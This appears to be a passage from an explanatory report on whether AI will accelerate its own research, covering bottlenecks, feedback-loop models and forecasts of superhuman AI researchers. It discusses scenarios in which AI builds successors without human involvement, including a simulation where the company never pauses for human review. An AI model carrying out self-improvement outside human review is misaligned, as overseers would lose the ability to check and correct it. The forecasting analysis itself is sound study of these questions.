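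The main reply is that people can change the slow steps. Software engineering is an example. Kwa's analysis implies that if coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold. Some of that code may have had little value, but the company clearly didn't keep the old ratio of code to other work.

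Clinical trials could change too, and Amodei expects better drugs to need shorter ones. A trial needs many patients mainly because most drugs have small effects that are hard to tell from chance. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval in under a year, partly because they worked very well and partly because companies overlapped stages they would normally run one after another. Brand suggests that better simulations could replace some physical experiments.

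These methods help more with some diseases than with others. Covid-19 spread so fast that enough volunteers fell ill within months to show that the vaccines worked. A drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later can't be tested that quickly unless researchers find an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts who will get the disease. To show that the sign is reliable, they first have to follow people for many years, though they may be able to use existing blood samples and medical records. AI could therefore speed up some parts of medicine tenfold and others hardly at all.

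### Faster only where a computer can check

AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate without making the rest of science accelerate too. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms. Broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy, benefit from better algorithms but don't have to improve for the loop to continue.

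Broad capabilities accelerate only if the feedback loop is strong enough to offset any decline in how much they gain from better algorithms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency is 1.2. Because this is above 1, efficiency grows at a rising rate. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in algorithms reduces the benefit of the next 1% to broad capabilities by 0.3%. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

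Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if AI overtakes people at improving algorithms but lacks the data to overtake them at other practical work. Training on automatically checked tasks can supply endless practice at programming and mathematics, but not the results of experiments that nobody has done. METR (2026) reported in June that when progress was easy to verify, as in finding vulnerabilities, agents at AI companies could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they did much worse on other work.

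Cunningham and colleagues expect even a narrow acceleration to reach beyond AI, to many parts of mathematics and most programming. They say the gains could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. But a narrow acceleration would bring in less money than a broad one, because customers pay for useful work rather than better algorithms. AI companies would then have less to spend on chips, which would weaken the feedback loop between revenue and AI progress.

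The record up to December 2026 fits this picture, with rapid gains in finding vulnerabilities and proving theorems and little change in most other fields. But the lack of change could also reflect the delay between research and its results. Even if AI had instantly designed the molecule for a new drug in January 2026, the drug would not reach patients until about 2035 at the usual pace of testing. The number of approved drugs therefore can't yet show whether AI has sped up medicine. The first signs would be more drugs passing the second phase of trials, or trials reaching a clear answer sooner.

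## What do forecasters expect, and why do they differ?

Forecasts about AI research usually give a date for a milestone, such as an AI that can replace human researchers. An early date could result from progress that keeps accelerating or from a jump to a faster but steady pace, so the date alone doesn't show which to expect. Many well-known forecasts also predate November 2026, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

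### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

The day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better AI would help researchers build the next improvement sooner. She estimated that Anthropic's researchers were already getting about ten times as much done.

Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel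 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment. They calculate from it that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of that by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

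| What they extended into the future | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The extra help that each ECI point gives researchers | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

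The estimates based on judgement, automation and staff reports leave out any further speed-up from automation. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 or 2028 even if progress stayed at its new pace.

The February date is the least reliable. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded more than 96% of even their most aggressive simulations, which had not predicted the speed-up. They looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion, and an undiscovered flaw in the model could make the remaining simulations wrong too. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

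In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

In May, before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Import AI 455* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, his estimate for 2027 was 30%, and he relied mainly on benchmark trends. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said he expects progress to speed up further.

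Clark's 60% is the chance that AI research can run without people, which is different from the chance that it then accelerates. Each AI could build a better successor and progress could still be linear, if each successor took longer to build than the last, as in the objection to Good's argument.

### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that runaway self-improvement depends on three assumptions: that models can keep producing better models, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks all three fail because of friction.

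Some of the friction arises because AI agents are good at research that improves a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML when he was a doctoral student. It was supposed to find better model designs automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

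Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem. People will also still decide which projects get computing power, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

OpenAI's records support him on the returns to more agents, since its researchers' token use has grown far faster than the number of experiments they run. METR's assessment conflicts with his view less than it may seem to, because he expected a huge step forward in 2026 and then a return to steadier progress. He doesn't say on what scale this later progress would be linear. A straight line on the ECI would mean exponential growth in effective compute, so his forecast conflicts with Cotra's only if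 ECI scores keep accelerating.

### A burst that runs out

In Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress can accelerate and later stop accelerating. The simulation starts when AI takes over all AI research. From then on, the AI company gets no new chips and never pauses for people to review the work.

The outcome depends mainly on three numbers. One is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They based this partly on the five interviews about a company with 900 times as much mental labour. The researchers interviewed guessed that overall progress would be about five times as fast, but when they estimated each source of the gain separately, they got 14 times.

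The other two numbers are r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, and how far software is from its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls below 1 and the burst ends.

The simulation gives a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, a 40% chance of that much progress in four months, and about a 10% chance of ten years' progress in four months. Thirty years' progress in one year would require an entirely new approach to AI or far more room for better software than Davidson and Houlden expect.

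AI could make three years of progress in one without self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and new computing power the other half. If software suddenly improves eight times as fast and computing power stops growing, AI advances at a steady four times its recent pace. Their headline result of three years' progress in one therefore includes both a one-time jump in pace and a pace that keeps rising.

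After METR's assessment, Davidson considered acceleration more likely than before, but he was less confident of it than the AI Futures Project.

### What groups said in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

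A threefold acceleration may be closer than those answers suggest, because the comparison period ended before the first reasoning models appeared. The best ECI scores have since risen 2.3 times as fast as those of models without reasoning training. If each ECI point represents the same percentage increase in effective compute, progress would have to speed up by only about another 30% to reach threefold. The comparison is rough, since METR defined equal performance by the models' economic value rather than a benchmark index. The faster pace would also have to begin by January 2027 and last for two years.

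The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed these medians considerably.

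*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The participants agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they may also be more likely to believe in the technology they chose to build.

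The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth". Someone who expected steady exponential growth could have accepted or rejected this definition. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many through papers and workshops on related subjects, so the participants had probably thought about AI self-improvement more than most AI researchers have.

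### Who has been wrong?

The writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and concluded that most were too slow (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list.

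Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Even people who follow AI closely have had to revise their forecasts within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would have a 50% success time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR had few tasks that long, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

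Leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. Todd found that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to eighteen. The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI rapidly taking over AI research in 2027, the year they then thought most likely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But Lifland and colleagues now think AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

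Their forecasts have changed accordingly. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding slipped to late 2029, then returned to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still overestimate how much AI will speed up research. The largest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

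### Four sources of disagreement

Forecasters who agree on how a feedback loop works can reach opposite conclusions from slightly different values of r. Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump follows almost directly from the range they chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6. On their logarithmic scale, 58% of that range lies above 1. Halving both ends would lower the chance to 27%, and doubling them would raise it to 90%. The estimate of r could easily be off by a factor of two, since changing the estimate of yearly software progress from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r. Naam, who sees no sign of an explosion, also thinks each improvement in AI adds far less to research effort than Davidson and Houlden do.

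Computing power matters both when AI takes over research and afterwards. With equal weights and no duplication penalty, 900 times as much thinking would make research 30 times as fast at ρ = 0, 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 5 times at ρ = −0.4. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial jump includes all three speedups. But their simulation of the period after the jump assumes that ρ is 0, so a shortage of experiments never caps the pace. Lambert expects the time needed to run experiments to remain one of the final bottlenecks.

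He expects the other to be the judgement of the best few researchers. Lifland and colleagues treat judgement as one more ability that improves with each model. In the typical simulation that matched the recent speed-up, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed worse judgement than that, but those agents ran on publicly available models, which are weaker than the ones Anthropic uses internally.

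The date of superintelligence depends most on whether the recent speed-up compounds. In their calculations, Lifland and colleagues use an AI-driven pace of 1.2 times the old one in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The table extends those two figures by a year.

| What happens after November 2026 | Pace in November 2027 | Years of progress at the old pace gained in that year |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
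| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.7 times | 2.2 |
| It rises by 42% every six months | 3.4 times | 2.5 |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 9.6 times | 4.1 |

Even if the pace doubles in a year, as in the third row, AI gains only 2.5 years' worth of progress. Superintelligence would arrive within that year only if it were less than 2.5 years away at the old pace, or if the help from AI grew as in the last row. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that kind of growth for AI's help with coding.

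Lifland and colleagues think recent ECI points have each added more to AI's help than earlier points did, which would make the speed-up compound faster. But on Cotra's estimate of that help, the average gain per point over the past year was no higher than for earlier models. METR would have to repeat its assessment to settle this. The four rows imply that by May 2027 the pace will be 1.7, 2.2, 2.4 or 3.5 times the old one. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible in 2026, so an equally uncertain measurement could at best distinguish the last row from the others.
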